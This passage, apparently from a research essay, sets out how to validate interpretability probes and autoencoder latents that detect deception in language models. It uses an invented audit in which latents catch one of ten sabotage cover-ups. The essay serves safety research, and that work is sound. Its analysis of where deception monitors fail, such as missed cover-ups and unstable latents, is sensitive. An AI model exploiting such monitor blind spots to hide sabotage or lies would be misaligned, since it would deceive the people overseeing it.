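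Different definitions can also change which program ranks higher. LinkAppend beat LingMess on four of the five datasets that neither had trained on and whose guidelines differ from OntoNotes, but lost on the fifth, LitBank, by 64.3 to 65.5. Porada suggests this is because LitBank's annotators marked only some kinds of entity, so a program that outputs fewer mentions loses less there. *Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics* reports results consistent with this. It tested two versions of another program on LitBank, one trained on LitBank and one on OntoNotes, and averaged the scores over types of entity. Both versions scored 0.53 on linking when given the correct mentions. The version trained on LitBank scored 0.78 on finding the mentions, compared with 0.48 for the other, so it had mainly learned what LitBank counts as a mention.

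A harder test may measure a different ability. Winograd schemas are puzzles in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Porada found that the language model Llama 3.1 70B got 82% of 273 such puzzles right and a specialised coreference program got 71%. But on pronouns in ordinary text, the specialised program scored six points higher on each of two datasets. Likewise, a probe that detects an elaborate insider-trading scheme may not detect a plain lie.

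Deception has nearly the same problem with definitions. Whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying depends on what counts as lying, so more data can't settle it. A sounder claim would use the definition in place of the disputed word, for example "this probe detects statements that contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant". Researchers could also label the same transcripts under each definition and report both results. If the probe does well under both, the dispute doesn't matter for that probe.

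Porada argues that keeping only the cases that every definition includes doesn't solve the problem in coreference, because researchers still have to say what they are measuring. This restriction would also remove many of the borderline cases on which an alarm is most likely to go wrong. Bean and colleagues suggest stating what a contested concept excludes, which for deception might be honest mistakes and fiction the user asked for.

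### An audit of 1,000 transcripts

Suppose a safety team claims that three latents together represent deception in a model. Annotators have read 1,000 transcripts and judged 100 deceptive. Of those 100, 70 contain false statements, 20 conceal something, and 10 cover up sabotage. No two latents fire on the same transcript. The numbers are invented.

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Any of the three |
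|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements caught, of 70 | 68 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Concealments caught, of 20 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Sabotage cover-ups caught, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms, of 900 honest transcripts | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Precision | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Recall for all deception | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| F1 for all deception | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

The team could truthfully report that the latents have a mean precision of 0.96, that the best one has an F1 of 0.80, or that all three together have an F1 of 0.91. A reader could not learn from any of these numbers that the latents miss nine of the ten cover-ups. The mean precision is especially misleading because latent C, which has perfect precision but is nearly useless, contributes a third of it.

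Recall is 10% on cover-ups and 97% and 90% on the other two subtypes, so the overall 87% would fall to about 27% if 80 of the 100 deceptive transcripts were cover-ups and the other 20 were split evenly between the other subtypes. The latents caught one of the ten cover-ups, which gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of 0.3% to 45%. That is enough to reject the claim that the latents reliably detect cover-ups, but ten examples are too few to estimate how poorly they do.

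The matching rule explains the difference between 0.80 and 0.91, so a team that chooses the rule after seeing the results can choose the better number. The team could also add latents that fire on the missed cover-ups. Suppose the autoencoder has 1,000 latents that each fire on a single transcript, chosen at random. On average, these would cover 63% of all transcripts, including about six of the nine missed cover-ups. Adding those six latents would raise recall on sabotage from 10% to about 70% without adding any false alarms, even though the latents have nothing to do with sabotage.

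Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give a general reason to distrust this kind of repair. They argue, following the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation is hard to vary, so nobody can easily adjust it to fit data that contradict it. They call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true and k(E) measures how complex E is. Each added latent improves the fit to the transcripts at hand but makes the explanation longer. They also separate fit to the data that researchers had when they formed an explanation from success on data they didn't have. On new transcripts, the six added latents would catch almost nothing. The team should therefore choose its latents, rule and thresholds on one set of transcripts and score them once on another.

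Step 4 is to check whether the latents fail at finding deception or at telling the kinds apart. The latents put all 87 transcripts they found in the right subtype, so their weakness is entirely in finding deception. A team that only wants to detect deception could stop there, but a claim that the model distinguishes lying from concealment also depends on the sorting. The parallel with coreference is only partial, since the transcripts are given in advance.

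Flagging every transcript and flagging none would both be useless in this audit. Flagging every transcript gets an F1 of 0.18, far below the three latents' 0.91, but it would get 0.67 if half the transcripts were deceptive. Flagging none gets 90% accuracy, compared with the latents' 98.3%, so accuracy is a poor score when deception is rare.

Probes also need a test with random labels. Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even if the activations contain no information about the label. A probe can also memorise which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control for this, in which researchers give each word a random label and check whether the probe can learn those labels too. If it can, its success on the real concept is weaker evidence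 that the model represents that concept.

A control with random labels can miss some easy ways to get a good score. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes to tell chat messages written by AI from messages written by people. When Laubrock shuffled the labels, the probes fell to chance, so they had not simply memorised the messages. But a classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUROC of about 0.89, compared with about 0.83 for the typical probe. (Laubrock reports d′, a measure from signal detection theory, converted to AUROC here and below.) The activations did contain the information, but it was also available from word counts alone. An untrained network is another useful baseline because it also preserves such regularities in the text.

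False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of transcript. Four false alarms in 900 honest transcripts is a rate of 0.4%. But suppose ten of those transcripts are about lying, for example because a user wanted help with a novel about a con man, and all four false alarms are among them. The rate for honest transcripts about lying is then 40%. If a company serves fraud investigators, half of its honest transcripts might be about lying, and its overall rate would be 20%.

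Ten transcripts are again too few for a precise rate, but four false alarms among them would justify testing the subject of lying as a nuisance variable. The team could edit honest transcripts to add or remove that subject and see whether the latents switch on or off. Klein treats passing such a test as necessary evidence of validity, but not as proof. Mueller and colleagues used an easier check that needs no edits, testing each probe on every other labelled concept as well as its own. For example, a probe for positive sentiment should perform at chance when predicting whether a sentence is about science. Their probes generally did perform at chance on other concepts.

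Based on these figures, the team could say that latents A and B detect false statements and concealments in transcripts like these, except perhaps in conversations about lying. The figures don't establish whether the model itself uses the latents.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence into three levels, using refusal as its example. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents it there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they may claim that effect for the conditions they tested, but they haven't shown that they found the only mechanism. Claiming that a certain change would have made the model refuse one particular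 jailbreak requires further assumptions about what stays fixed.

Joshi and colleagues also compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the method showed. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

The classic test of whether a model uses a concept is to find the direction that a probe reads, delete it from the activations, and measure how much worse the model does. Researchers should compare the damage with that from deleting random directions, since any deletion may do some harm. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) ran this kind of test on small models trained on strings of brackets. A probe could read how deeply a bracket was nested, but deleting the directions it read did no harm on the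 harder test strings. Yet other interventions showed that this information helped determine which earlier brackets the models attended to. A removal test with no effect is therefore only weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

Adding a direction has the opposite weakness. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied whether audio models use a speaker's tone of voice. Adding more of a "tone" direction just before the answer changed the model's answers, which shows that the direction can affect them but not that the unedited model makes full use of it. The study therefore also used activation patching, which copies in activations from other recordings, and the two methods agreed. Patching is a better test because those activations occur naturally and are less likely to make the model produce its answer in a way it otherwise never would.

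The size of an effect matters as well as its existence. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) replaced two kinds of information about a speaker's emotion. In all ten conditions, replacing the part that lines up with the model's own output changed answers more than a random replacement did, by 0.018 to 0.363. Replacing emotional information outside that part had a statistically significant effect in five conditions, but none of those effects exceeded 0.021. A paper that reported only significance could claim that the model "uses" both kinds of information.

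A component can be enough to produce an answer without being needed for it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that restoring selected components recovered about 85% of the answers in one test. The components were both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of examples. In many other examples, the model could presumably reach the answer by another route. This matters to a safety team because switching off a latent won't stop a behaviour that the model can produce another way.

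Laubrock's study has the clearest case of a concept that a model represents but does not use correctly. The models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In all six base models (models before any training as assistants), a probe separated true from false negated statements perfectly, but the models' own answers were less accurate.

| Model | Probe | Answers of the base model | Answers after fine-tuning |
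|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The base version of Apertus tended to rank true statements below false ones. Fine-tuning on example conversations corrected both models' answers but did not change the probe's score. The score therefore did not distinguish a model that used the truth from one that got it backwards.

Laubrock then copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base models. At layer 16, copying the activations at the few tokens after the statement was enough to repair the answers. The effect of copying the statement's own activations depended on the layer. In OLMo 2, copying them transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12 and none from layer 20 onward. A researcher who tested only one layer could have concluded either that the statement's representation was responsible for the repair or that it played no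 role.

In the audit, the team would zero the three latents on transcripts where the model deceives and see whether the model still deceives. For comparison, the team should also zero random latents that fire about as often. *Decodability is Not Causality* recommends first checking that the autoencoder's reconstruction preserves the signal under study. Otherwise, a null result might reflect only what the autoencoder lost.

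### Repeating the test

Even a careful test can depend on one training run, one set of instructions or one source of text. There are strong reasons to vary all three. Many latents don't recur under a new random seed, and Noël could reverse a comparison between models by changing the prompts. In Laubrock's work, probes trained to recognise AI-written newspaper text typically had an AUROC of about 0.97 on such text. In the Gemma 3 models, these probes scored about 0.37 on chat messages, a failure that more testing on newspaper text would not have revealed. They tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones.

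Each repetition should change only one thing. Newer coreference programs appeared much better than older ones, but they also used stronger language models. When Porada gave them all the same language model, the newest programs' lead over one from 2018 shrank to less than a point. Comparing probes trained on different models has the same problem, because a higher score may be due to a better model rather than a better probe.

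For the audit, the team would retrain the autoencoder with several seeds, collect transcripts from another source, and report the range of results, including the worst. If latent A had no counterpart in the other runs, it could still work as a detector, but the team would have less reason to call it the model's own representation of lying.

### Is the procedure worth the trouble?

The most practical objection is that interventions take a lot of work. Joshi and colleagues accept that they require many experiments and people to judge the outputs. The order of the steps reduces this work because a claim can fail before any intervention is needed. In the audit, the claim about sabotage fails at step 3, before anyone has edited a transcript or changed an activation.

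It is harder to reduce the labelling needed for rare cases. If one transcript in 100 contains a cover-up, as in the audit, annotators would have to read about 10,000 transcripts to find 100 cover-ups. Generating cover-ups artificially takes less work, but a probe may then learn the template that produced them. Reading that many transcripts seems too much work for exploratory research, where a wrong lead wastes a few weeks, but it is easier to justify for an alarm that people will rely on.

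A deeper objection is that labels impose human categories on a model that may have different ones. Joshi and colleagues compare this risk to topic modelling, where people have given meaningful names to arbitrary clusters of words, and suggest that some of what a model represents may need new words. A latent with a low F1 for "deception" could be tracking something real that no annotator labelled.

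This is a good reason not to call such a latent meaningless, but the test is still needed because whoever names a latent "deception" has already chosen a human category. The safety team also needs that category, because sabotage does the same damage whether or not the model groups it with other lies. If a latent fires consistently on a category that doesn't match the labels, it makes sense to rename the latent and test the new name on new data.

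Researchers who compare many methods have a reasonable case for a single score, since nobody can study a separate table for each of 90 autoencoders. Averaging several measures can reduce the faults of such a score, but it only cancels errors that are independent. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that many flawed tests of language models should together give a better estimate, but also finds that when researchers use existing statistical methods to extract general abilities from many test scores, the "ability" they get is often little more than model size. Similarly, averaging ten F1 scores wouldn't remove the fault they share if they all come from data in which deception and talk of lying occur together. A single score is good enough for ranking similar methods on the same data, provided that the researchers also publish the scores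 behind it, but it shouldn't decide whether anyone relies on a latent.

Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, would avoid much of this by judging interpretability on its success at well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is informative about another only if it carries over, which their stricter tests are meant to establish. They cite sparse-autoencoder probes that failed when the data changed. Their reply is convincing for general claims about a model, but less so if a team claims only that a probe worked on a certain kind of transcript and tests it again whenever the transcripts change.

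### Claims that need fewer steps

The steps needed to test a claim depend on what it asserts. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that methods for sorting inputs into two classes require less exact knowledge of a model's features than methods for editing a single fact.

| Claim | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about deception | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| This autoencoder matches labelled concepts better than that one | 1, 2, 5, 8 |
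| Changing this direction changes how often the model deceives | 1, 2, 5, 7, 8 |
| This probe is a reliable alarm in this setting | 1–6, 8 |
| These latents are how the model represents deception | All |

The claim about information still needs the nuisance test, because the information might be about something other than the concept. High recall on every subtype isn't necessary, since any reliable difference is enough. For the claim about changing a direction, the baseline in step 5 is a random direction of the same length, and the test should also measure effects on other behaviour.

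The team can skip step 7 for an alarm because the alarm only has to go off when the model deceives, whether or not the signal plays a part in the deception. But if the model doesn't use the signal, further training could remove it without making the model more honest, so the team would need to test the alarm again after every update.
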